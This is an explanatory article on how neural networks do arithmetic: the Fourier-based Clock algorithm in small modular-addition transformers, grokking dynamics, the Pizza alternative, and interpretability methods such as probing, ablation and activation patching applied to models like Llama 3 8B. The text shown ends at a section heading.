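# Arithmetic algorithms in toy models and arithmetic heuristics in pretrained language models

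## Arithmetic inside a transformer and how it is studied

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from its inputs to its outputs. Researchers examine the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the values it computes along the way. Arithmetic is a common test case because every sum has one right answer, examples are easy to generate, and researchers already know several ways of adding that they can compare with what they find.

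Some of this work concerns toy models, small networks that researchers train from scratch on one narrow task so that they can study the mechanism. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a one-layer toy model that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. (Grokking is a late jump in accuracy on unseen examples, long after a network has fitted its training examples.) They found that the model ran a single compact algorithm built from sines and cosines. A pretrained language model is a large network that has learned to predict the next piece of general text. A capable one can also add, continuing "36 + 59 =" with 95, which raises the question of whether it runs the same kind of algorithm.

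Correct answers alone can't show which rule a network follows, so researchers have to look inside it. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, illustrate the problem with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If a learner has only ever added numbers below 57, its answers fit addition and "quus" equally well. Quus is a made-up operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. In practice, the addition models that Barman and colleagues tested scored almost perfectly on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones.

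### A prompt on its way through the layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into units of text called tokens. In Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with about eight billion weights and 32 layers, every whole number below 1,000 is a single token, so "36 + 59 =" becomes four tokens: 36, the plus sign, 59 and the equals sign. The model then converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. This vector starts the residual stream at that token's position, and each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it.

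Each layer contains two kinds of component, one of which is the attention head, which moves information between positions. As Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a head forms a "query" at the current position, compares it with a "key" at each earlier position, and copies over a blend of information from those positions, weighted by how well their keys match the query. Heads cannot move information from later positions to earlier ones, so the position of 36 never receives anything about 59, and the model cannot compute the sum before the third token.

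The other component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works within one position. It consists of thousands of neurons, each of which responds to an input pattern and has an output vector. If neuron *n* responds with strength hₙ and has the output vector vₙ, the MLP adds h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … to the stream. After the last layer, unembedding turns the vector at the equals sign into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model then converts the logits into probabilities, and it has the sum right if the token 95 has the highest probability.

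In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied where addition happens in Llama 3 8B by removing connections until the model failed on sums of three numbers. Through roughly the first fifteen layers, they replaced the state at each position with its average over many other prompts that had the same token in that position, so no position had information about the other numbers. They then let the last position receive information from the others for only two layers before blocking access again. The stripped-down model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model solves. Evidently, the numbers can reach the last token within two layers about halfway through the model, and the rest of the computation can happen at that token.

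### Residues, waves and the Fourier domain

The residue of a number is its remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus, so 14 has residue 4 modulo 10. Modular addition keeps only the residue of the sum. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual example of a clock, which has modulus 12, so five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With modulus 113, 36 + 59 is still 95, but 100 + 50 is 37. Ordinary addition involves addition modulo 10, because the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers added. For example, 36 + 59 ends in 5 because 6 + 9 = 15.

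Residues repeat as one counts upwards, so periodic functions can represent them. The function sin(2πn/10) has period 10, so it takes the same value at 4, 14 and 24. It also takes the same value at 1 and 4, so the sine alone cannot identify the last digit. The sine and cosine of the angle together give a point on a circle, with a different point for each of the ten last digits, spaced 36 degrees apart. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. For example, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324 degrees. Their sum is 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the angle for 5, the last digit of 15. The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues found, relies on this fact.

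Any function defined on the numbers from 0 to 999 can be written as a sum of sines and cosines with periods 1,000, 500, 333⅓ and so on down to 2. The discrete Fourier transform finds how much of each wave the function contains, and the resulting list describes the function in the Fourier domain. The description is sparse if only a few entries differ much from zero. A function that equals 1 at every multiple of ten and 0 elsewhere is sparse because, apart from a constant, it needs only the periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. A function that equals 1 at the number 36 and 0 everywhere else is as far from sparse as possible, since it contains every wave in equal strength. Because not every function is sparse, finding sparsity in a network is informative. In the toy model of Nanda and colleagues, the vectors that represent the input numbers could have used 56 different frequencies, but only six had a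 significant size.

### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers can read a network's internal state without changing it by using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained separately from the network. The probe takes the vector at some layer and position, computes weighted sums of its entries, and predicts a property such as the last digit of a number. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, trained such probes on Llama 3 8B to pick the answer to an arithmetic prompt out of 1,000 candidates. The probes succeeded only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards, which agrees well with the burst of transfer that Mamidanna and colleagues located.

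The logit lens applies the model's own unembedding step to an intermediate state, as if that state were the final one, and lists the top-ranked tokens. It needs no training. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) caution in *PatchLens* that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information those layers rely on may not appear as a top-ranked token.

A model's number vectors can contain a wave of period 10 without encoding the last digit in a form that a linear probe can read. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time, on the same ten billion tokens. Both developed number vectors with a clear spike at period 10 in the Fourier domain, and the LSTM's spike was larger. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a linear probe for the last digit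 scored 85 on the transformer and stayed at chance on the LSTM. Fu and colleagues also proved that such a probe cannot work without the spike, but that the spike does not guarantee it will work. In a simple case of their construction, each number below 100 is represented by the sum of its digits. The average sum rises with the last digit, and this pattern repeats every ten numbers, which produces a spike at period 10. But 5, 14, 23, 32, 41 and 50 are all represented by the value 5, so no probe can tell their last digits apart.

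A probe may perfectly decode a property that plays no part in what the network does. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. On the mainstream philosophical accounts they summarise, a state represents something only if it carries information about it, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent it. Probes test only the first condition. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes probes built from sine waves that decoded numbers with over 90% accuracy in most of the cases tried, across six language models. This is good evidence that the numbers can be read from the models in wave form, but it leaves open whether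 the models use that form to add.

Researchers have to intervene on a network to test whether it uses a given component. Ablation removes the component's contribution by setting it to zero or, somewhat better, to its average over many prompts. When Nanda and colleagues ablated the few frequencies on which their toy model seemed to rely, accuracy fell to chance; ablating the other 95% slightly improved performance. Results are seldom this clear. Ablation can put a network into states that do not occur in normal operation, and any drop in performance may come from that.

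Activation patching is more controlled, because it swaps in a value from another prompt. Nikankin and colleagues ran "21 + 17 =" and saved the activations. They then ran "226 − 68 =" with the output of one component replaced by its saved value, and watched whether the probability of 158 fell and that of 38 rose. With r for the original answer, r′ for the other one, and P and P* for probabilities before and after the swap, their measure of a component's effect is

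½ × [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ].

Both terms are relative changes, so a component can score high by lifting a very unlikely answer to a merely unlikely one.

According to Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, putting a foreign activation into a working run tests whether a component is necessary, while putting a good activation into a spoiled run tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can disagree. If two separate routes in a model can each deliver the last digit of a sum, breaking only one changes nothing, so both look idle, yet restoring either one in a spoiled run brings the digit back. Some networks also have backup components that do little until another component fails, and in one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they compensated for about 70% of the loss. A patching result holds only for the kind of prompt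 that the researchers tried.

Whether a direction appears to be used can also depend on which output is measured. Google's Gemma 4 12B writes its answers one digit at a time. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) found 13 directions in its residual stream that carry the number but do not affect the choice of the next digit, so a logit lens would miss them. Swapping the number in these directions between two answers with the same first digit did not change the digit being written, but it changed the following digit to match in 77.6% of cases. An experimenter who checked only the digit being written would have concluded that the directions were unused. Juan and colleagues also measured how much of the effect on the answer runs through wave-like directions. The 11 most wave-like ones accounted for 84% of it in Llama 3.1 8B but only 23% in Gemma, although both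 models can do the sums.

Patching many components one by one yields a circuit, the subset of components that carries out a task. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit reproduces on its own, and research groups do not all compute it alike. Nikankin and colleagues averaged out everything outside their circuit, took the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token (call this NL), and computed

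F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(full model) − NL(nothing)),

where NL(nothing) is the value after averaging out every component. Their circuit scored 0.96 across the four basic operations. This does not mean 96% right answers: whenever NL is below 1, some wrong token has come out ahead. Mamidanna and colleagues instead counted answers, taking the prompts that the full model gets right and asking how often the circuit does too. Their circuit for A + B + C scored 0.995 on that task, 0.854 on A + B, and 0.312 on A − B + C. A faithfulness score always belongs to a set of prompts as well as to a circuit.

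### Algorithm, heuristic and memorisation

Once a circuit is in hand, someone has to say what sort of thing it is, and the literature sorts candidates under three words.

**Memorisation** means storing a separate answer for each question. For two-digit addition, this would take a table of 8,100 entries, and the entry that gives 95 for 36 + 59 would not help with 36 + 58.

An **algorithm** is a short, fixed procedure that works for every input of a given kind. For example, to add 36 and 59 by column addition, you add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9. In *Mathematical Informatics*, Seiller (2026) formally defines an algorithm as a finite graph whose edges are labeled with operations on an abstract kind of data, independent of any machine that might run it.

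A **heuristic** is a simple rule that applies to some inputs and narrows down the answer without fully determining it. For example, a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and a number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties is between 80 and 98. When both rules apply, the only possible answers are 85 and 95. A third rule, that a number from 35 to 39 plus a number from 55 to 59 is at least 90, eliminates 85. Nikankin and colleagues found single neurons that behave like such rules, including one that responds when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180.

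The line between heuristics and algorithms is disputed. Column addition relies on a memorised table of digit sums, and a hundred rules, one for each pair of last digits, form a complete procedure for addition modulo 10. The forum post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* defends heuristics as the basic unit for explaining networks, but acknowledges that almost anything can be broken down into heuristics if the bag is large enough. Seiller's work suggests one reason the line is hard to draw. One textbook version of Euclid's method for finding a greatest common divisor subtracts repeatedly, while another takes a remainder in one step without specifying how. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, but not vice versa. Similarly, a network might implement "find the last digit, find the rough size, combine the two" while each of its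 neurons follows its own small rule. Whether its method counts as an algorithm would then depend on the level of description.

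## Addition modulo 113 in a one-layer transformer

In 2022, researchers at OpenAI first reported grokking, a late jump in accuracy, in small transformers learning tasks such as modular addition. It was unclear what changed inside the networks before the jump. Nanda and colleagues answered this for one network by working out its method from its weights. Most later work on arithmetic in neural networks starts from their result, including work that disputes how far it extends.

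The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112, followed by an equals sign, and has to output their sum modulo 113. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries with a 1 at the number's position and 0 everywhere else. This encoding contains no information about size or order, so 47 is no more similar to 48 than to 92. The embedding matrix turns each one-hot vector into a vector of 128 entries. A single transformer layer follows, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 ReLU neurons, which leave positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. The unembedding then produces 113 logits, one for each possible answer.

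There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. Nanda and colleagues trained the transformer on 30% of them, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, each a single update on all the training pairs. Strong weight decay shrank every weight by 0.1% at each update. Unless fitting the training pairs offset this decay, a weight would lose nearly two-thirds of its size in 1,000 epochs. The network soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy came close to 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

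### Adding angles at five frequencies

Nanda and colleagues call the network's method Fourier multiplication, and later authors call it the Clock algorithm. It places the numbers on several circles, one for each frequency. On the circle for frequency k, the number a is at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113, so counting from 0 to 112 and then wrapping around to 0 takes k full turns. The network relies on five key frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

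The embedding supplies cos(wₖa), sin(wₖa), cos(wₖb) and sin(wₖb) for each key frequency. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, following the angle-addition identities:

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

The output weights then compare the result with every candidate answer c:

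cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) = cos(wₖ(a + b)) cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a + b)) sin(wₖc)

This last step is easy for a network because each output stands for one fixed c, so the weights can store cos(wₖc) and sin(wₖc) as constants. The logit for c is a weighted sum of cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. All five cosines reach their maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which is true only for the correct answer among the 113 candidates. The network doesn't have to check whether the sum exceeds 112 and subtract 113, because subtracting 113 would not change any of the cosines.

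For example, 47 + 92 = 139, which is 26 modulo 113. At frequency 14, a number n is at 14n/113 of a turn round the circle. Ignoring whole turns, 47 is at 93/113 of a turn and 92 is at 45/113. These add up to 138/113, a full turn plus 25/113, which is the position of 26. The cosine addition identity gives 0.443 × (−0.802) − (−0.897) × 0.597 = 0.180, the cosine of 25/113 of a turn.

The table shows cos(wₖ(139 − c)) for the right answer and three wrong ones, with all five frequencies weighted equally.

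| Frequency k | c = 26 | c = 27 | c = 34 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

Frequency 14 alone would rank 26 first, but only narrowly. Its wave repeats about every 8.07 numbers, so 34, which is eight above the right answer, scores 0.998 against 1 for 26. To be confident on a margin that small, the network would need enormous weights, which weight decay penalises. Adding frequency 35 sharply lowers the score of 34, but 10 scores well on both frequencies. Adding frequency 52 lowers the score of 10. With all five frequencies, the best wrong answers are 10 and 42, which score 2.59 each, compared with 5 for 26. The number right next to the correct answer, 27, scores −1.97, so wrong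 answers don't score higher just for being close to 26.

The frequencies vary from run to run. When Nanda and colleagues trained the same network from four other random starting points, each run produced a different set of three or four frequencies.

### Evidence from the weights and outputs

The logits depend almost entirely on the MLP, since removing the direct path around it leaves accuracy unchanged. Multiplying the MLP's output weights by the unembedding therefore gives one matrix that converts the 512 neuron activations into 113 logits. If the Clock account is right, this matrix should need only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt it from those ten with a residual under 0.55% of its norm, so the matrix has approximately rank 10.

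They then measured the neurons' contribution along each direction for all pairs of inputs. A single term, either cos(wₖ(a + b)) or sin(wₖ(a + b)), explained 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance. The fits also closely followed the angle-addition identities. For example, the best fit along the cosine direction for frequency 14 was 44.6 cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − 43.6 sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb), and the identity requires the two coefficients to be equal.

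In the final test, Nanda and colleagues fitted a sum of five cosines, with one coefficient each, to the network's logits, of which there are about 1.4 million across all pairs. The sum explained 95% of the logits' variance. When they replaced the logits with this formula, the test loss (a measure of error that is zero when the network gives every right answer a probability of 1) fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part that the formula misses makes the network slightly worse on balance. Removing the ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

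Later work supports these results. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, rebuilt the published network and found that it gets all 12,769 pairs right, with the same tiny loss. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) treats the sum of cosines as the established explanation and reports that networks trained on addition modulo 31 also depend on a few frequencies.

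### How the network multiplies

The angle-addition identities require the network to multiply a term that depends on a by a term that depends on b, and the evidence for this step is the least direct. The reading notes *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model* object that finding cos(wₖ(a + b)) in the neurons shows that the sum is present by the end of the network, which its accuracy already implied, but not how the network computed it.

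Nanda and colleagues partly explain how the network computes the required products. An attention head multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight. In this network, each head's weight on the first number is close to 0.5 plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b, at a single frequency. Two of the four heads also copy information at the frequency of their attention weights, 35 for one and 52 for the other, which produces these products. The other two heads have almost exactly opposite attention patterns, and together they amplify the embeddings.

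The evidence for the remaining products comes from curve fitting. Of the 512 neurons, 433 have more than 85% of their variance explained by a degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Replacing all 433 with their polynomials raised the loss by only 3%. The fits describe the neurons' computation very well, but they are not a step-by-step derivation from the weights.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, supplied such a derivation for a simpler network, which has no attention and adds the two inputs before they reach the neurons. Each neuron there responds to a single frequency with its own phase φ, so its input is proportional to

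cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).

Squaring this produces a term in cos(w(a + b) + 2φ), which contains the angle of the sum. A ReLU has a similar effect because it equals half its input plus half the input's absolute value, and the absolute value acts much like a square. The linear halves cancel across neurons with different phases. He et al. tested this on a network trained with modulus 23 by replacing the ReLU with other functions after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with the unchanged input or its cube.

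The squared factor cos²(w(a − b)/2) does not cancel, so it weakens the signal for some input pairs and produces false peaks at 2a and 2b. These peaks are half as high as the true one if the neurons cover every frequency and phase evenly. For 47 + 92 modulo 113, they would fall at 94 and 71. Some other small models use a method called the Pizza algorithm, which depends much more on the difference between the inputs.

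Even in the original network, the multiplication is only approximate away from the inputs it was trained on. Adding angles amounts to multiplying complex numbers, and exact multiplication turns a tiny circle of inputs into another tiny circle. Fuentes and colleagues replaced the number embeddings with arbitrary points on the network's circles and measured how the MLP's output responded to small shifts. Tiny circles became ellipses, with a typical length of 1.9 to 2.6 times their width, depending on the frequency. The map also flipped them, as a mirror would, at between 1% and 21% of the points. The amount of distortion had almost no relation to the margin by which the right answer outscored the others. The network was trained on only 113 points on each circle, so nothing in training required the map to be regular between them.

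### Grokking as gradual progress

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to look for it earlier in training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits. It is low if the Clock algorithm alone would give good answers. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. It is low if the network can get its training answers without the algorithm, for example by memorising them.

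For the first 1,400 epochs, training loss and excluded loss fell together while test loss and restricted loss stayed high. In this memorisation phase, the network fits its training pairs without using the key frequencies. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, training and test loss barely moved, but restricted loss began to fall. Excluded loss rose, so the network was coming to depend on the key frequencies even for pairs it had already memorised. Nanda and colleagues call this phase circuit formation. In the third phase, cleanup, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, test loss dropped suddenly and the total size of the weights also fell sharply.

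So the algorithm was largely in place before the jump. The memorised material had kept the test score low by interfering with the right answer on unseen pairs. Weight decay would explain why the network discards this material, since memorisation takes more weight as the number of training pairs grows, while the Clock algorithm needs the same amount for any number of pairs.

The amount of data matters, as this account predicts. Networks trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalised without delay, while those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. With modulus 401, where 30% of the pairs is about 48,000 examples, the networks also generalised without delay. With modulus 53 and only about 840 examples, they generalised only after Nanda and colleagues raised the weight decay fivefold. Both of their measures require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses,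 so they cannot predict when the jump will come, and Nanda and colleagues had no other way to predict it.

### Later work on grokking

Newer evidence strengthens the claim that learning continues while the training loss looks flat. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, every network got all its training pairs right and its training loss varied by less than 8%, yet accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. When they fitted a new output layer to the hidden features using only the training pairs, it reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did. Their training method takes steps of fixed length even when the gradient is small, which helps the weights keep changing while the loss is flat, so the exact timings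 may not carry over to ordinary training.

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion for addition modulo 113 in *Two Speeds of Learning*. They found that the network's internal features improve slowly throughout training, while the final layer adapts faster and fits itself closely to the training examples. An influential earlier theory held that the features hardly change until grokking begins. Together, the two papers attribute more of the delay to the final layer and less to the features.

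The role of weight decay is more contested. Nanda and colleagues saw grokking only with some form of regularisation, which pushes a network towards simpler solutions. Weight decay worked, and so did dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. But in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) traced many failures to grok without regularisation to rounding. In these cases, training drives the network to a point where floating-point errors corrupt the softmax, the step that turns logits into probabilities. With a modified softmax, networks grokked without regularisation. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), networks learning addition modulo 97 without weight decay generalised slowly, after a long period of overfitting, while all those with weight decay generalised within 6,000 steps.

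Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, give weight decay only a supporting role. They argue that networks generalise by learning the symmetries of the task, which for addition are a + b = b + a and (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). Across 20 runs per task, networks reached perfect test accuracy once their violations of these laws fell below a certain level. The finding that training with hints about the symmetries speeds up grokking is stronger evidence, since any network that adds correctly satisfies both laws. Hwang and Park also trained a network to perfect test accuracy without weight decay, but they gave it 80% of the pairs. Nanda and colleagues had found no delay above 60%, although they did use weight decay, so this experiment is better evidence about whether weight decay is needed to generalise than about what causes the delay.

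Weight decay seems to strongly influence whether and when grokking happens, without being strictly required. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) assigned random answers to 10% of the training pairs and varied the weight decay. With no decay, the network memorised all the training pairs, including the wrong answers, and got no test pairs right. With a decay of 0.0001, it learned the rule but also memorised the wrong answers as exceptions. At 0.0005, it retained only the rule, and at 0.001, training failed altogether. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) describes the same two failures in transformers, memorisation when the decay is too weak and collapse when it is too strong.

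In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for how long the delay lasts. In the networks they analysed, weight decay keeps the outputs slightly short of their targets even after every training answer is right, and the remaining error keeps changing the features. The theory predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay, so halving either one doubles it. Thousands of small networks trained with different settings followed this rule, as did a one-block transformer that the theory does not strictly cover. But Pracher and colleagues point out that linear models, whose features never change, can show the same scaling. The scaling is therefore consistent with their mechanism but does not confirm it.

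Work by He and colleagues addresses why a network ends up with particular frequencies. Each neuron starts with a small random amount of every frequency, and the amounts grow independently. The frequency that is initially largest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows fastest and comes to dominate. This explains why different runs end up with different frequencies, but not why the transformer of Nanda and colleagues kept only five of the 56 possible. In He and colleagues' main experiments, each neuron had one frequency, but together the neurons covered all 11 that modulus 23 allows. During grokking, they saw test loss fall while the weights were still growing, with weight decay dominating only later, whereas Nanda and colleagues saw the weights shrinking well before test loss fell.

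Generalisation may not be permanent. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, kept training a small modular-addition transformer far beyond the usual stopping point, and its test accuracy fell back to chance while its training accuracy stayed perfect. The same happened to a network that classified handwritten digits, though adding weight decay made the fall smaller.

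### Whether the algorithm is mathematically natural

Sines and cosines look like a roundabout way to add two whole numbers. In an online exchange about the result, one commentator argued that this impression comes from imagining that the network receives the numbers 47 and 92. It actually receives a 1 at position 47 and a 1 at position 92, and has to produce a 1 at position 26. Write 1ₐ(t) for the function that equals 1 at t = a and 0 elsewhere. The task is then to compute

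Σₛ 1ₐ(t − s) 1_b(s) = 1ₐ₊_b(t),

with all positions taken modulo 113. Only the term with s = b and t − s = a survives, which puts the 1 at a + b. An operation of this form is a convolution, and the Fourier transform turns every convolution into separate multiplications, one for each frequency. It is essentially the only change of coordinates that does so for all convolutions at once. Seen this way, the network found the most convenient coordinates for the problem in the form it was given.

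Another participant replied that this argument proves too much. Adding one-hot numbers without a modulus is also a convolution, but the participant expected a network to do this by converting each position back into a magnitude and adding the magnitudes. The evidence offered for this was thin. It included a study in which networks did learn magnitudes, but their design forced them to add the two embeddings, which made that outcome almost inevitable. In another reply, a participant agreed that the algorithm is natural and mentioned someone who had come up with it independently when asked how they would solve the task as a transformer. The participant still considered the modulus crucial.

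Later theory supports the view that the network uses Fourier waves largely because the addition is modular. Wang and colleagues studied what a small two-layer network can learn from the training examples at the start of training, without assuming that Fourier waves would matter. For a fixed a, the answer for each b is a positions further round the circle. These shifts all have the same eigenvectors (patterns that a shift only multiplies by a constant), which are the Fourier waves. Each frequency can therefore grow almost independently of the others. The argument requires the shifts to wrap around, because on a range with two ends a shift pushes some numbers off the edge, and the shifts no longer share a full set of eigenvectors.

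The numbers can also be arranged around the circle in a different order. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents modulo 112. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 17 modulo 113. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 learned approximately this method. Its embeddings form waves at four key frequencies when the numbers are arranged by exponent, but show no clear pattern when they are in counting order.

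Ordinary addition has no such circle built in, but a network could still use one. The sum of two whole numbers below 100 never exceeds 198, so adding them modulo 199 gives the ordinary answer. A network trained on general text might not do anything similar, but researchers have since claimed that one such model, GPT-J, adds with a version of the Clock.

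## Other small models trained on modular arithmetic

The Clock came from one architecture, and fairly small changes to it can produce a network that seems to add differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed the attention weights so that every head copied equally from both numbers, which left the MLP as the only part that could combine them nonlinearly. Both networks learned the task and placed the numbers on circles, but the one with fixed attention appeared to use a new method, which Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza algorithm.

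### The Pizza algorithm

The Pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two inputs' positions on the circle. With w as the angle between neighbouring numbers, the average is the point

½ (cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

This midpoint usually lies inside the circle. The sum of the inputs determines which line through the centre it lies on, and their difference determines how far it is from the centre. On a 12-hour clock, with 30 degrees per hour, the midpoint for 2 + 3 is at 75 degrees and 0.97 of the way to the rim, while the midpoint for 1 + 4 is also at 75 degrees but only 0.71 of the way out. For 11 + 6, which also comes to 5 o'clock, the midpoint is at 255 degrees, on the other side of the centre. Pairs that add up to 5 therefore fall into two opposite slices, hence the name. Doubling the angle merges the slices at 150 degrees, the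 position of 5, because twice 75 is 150 and twice 255 is 510, a full turn plus 150.

The Clock has to multiply a term in a by a term in b, whereas the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons produce easily. They suffice because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. At each frequency, the logit for a candidate answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

and the Clock's logit is the second factor alone.

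The extra factor is a weakness because the midpoint of two opposite numbers is always the centre of the circle, whatever their sum. On the 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is odd, but some pairs come close. Using several circles reduces the problem, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. The Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in its embeddings, and 91.4% when they kept three.

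Zhong and colleagues used two measures to distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the two input embeddings. It should be near 1 for the Pizza, which uses only the sum of the embeddings, and lower for the Clock, where the effect of changing a depends on b. The network with fixed attention scored 99.37% and the one with ordinary attention 33.36%. The second measure, distance irrelevance, is the standard deviation of the correct answers' logits among input pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A low value means that the difference explains most of the variation, as the Pizza formula implies. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention 0.85.

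To find out when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues replaced each attention pattern M with αM + (1 − α)J, where J is a matrix of ones. Setting α = 0 gives constant attention, and α = 1 gives ordinary attention. As α rose, the trained networks switched sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like scores, and wider networks switched at a higher α. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than attention, because each attention weight is still a single number. They also think some networks near the boundary are hybrids, in which some circles work as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

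### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Zhong and colleagues established that the MLP doubles the angle by running it on every input, which left open how the neurons do it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, answered this for a constant-attention transformer with 512 neurons. Most of its neurons respond mainly to one frequency, and their output weights form a wave of the same frequency. If the input wave has phase φ, the output wave has a phase of almost exactly 2φ. The phases are also spread roughly evenly around the circle, so the sum over all neurons of one frequency approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

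∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)).

Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under this curve. The neuron's phase determines where the curve is sampled, which sets the rectangle's height, and the size of the neuron's weights sets the width. The Pizza factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is the same for every rectangle, so it only scales the total.

The network's sums differed from the exact integrals by 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues also used the weights to prove upper bounds on this error without running the network on every pair. These bounds were loose, at 48% to 70%, partly because the proof could not account for neighbouring errors that cancel. They trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. In those 100 networks, the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

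One result did not fit. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the network's logits, while the Pizza formula explained only 86%. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)),

which supports the right answer most strongly where the Pizza factor is close to zero. Zhong and colleagues had noticed circles at these doubled frequencies but judged that they mattered little to the predictions. When they compared the formulas, they kept one circle at a time, which removed the correction. The Pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 75%.

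A network can therefore use the Pizza algorithm and still produce logits that look like a Clock's. This weakens one part of the case for the Clock, since a good fit between a sum of cosines and the logits is little evidence of how the network combined its inputs. However, Nanda and colleagues had separate evidence of multiplication in two attention heads.

### Whether the Clock and the Pizza really differ

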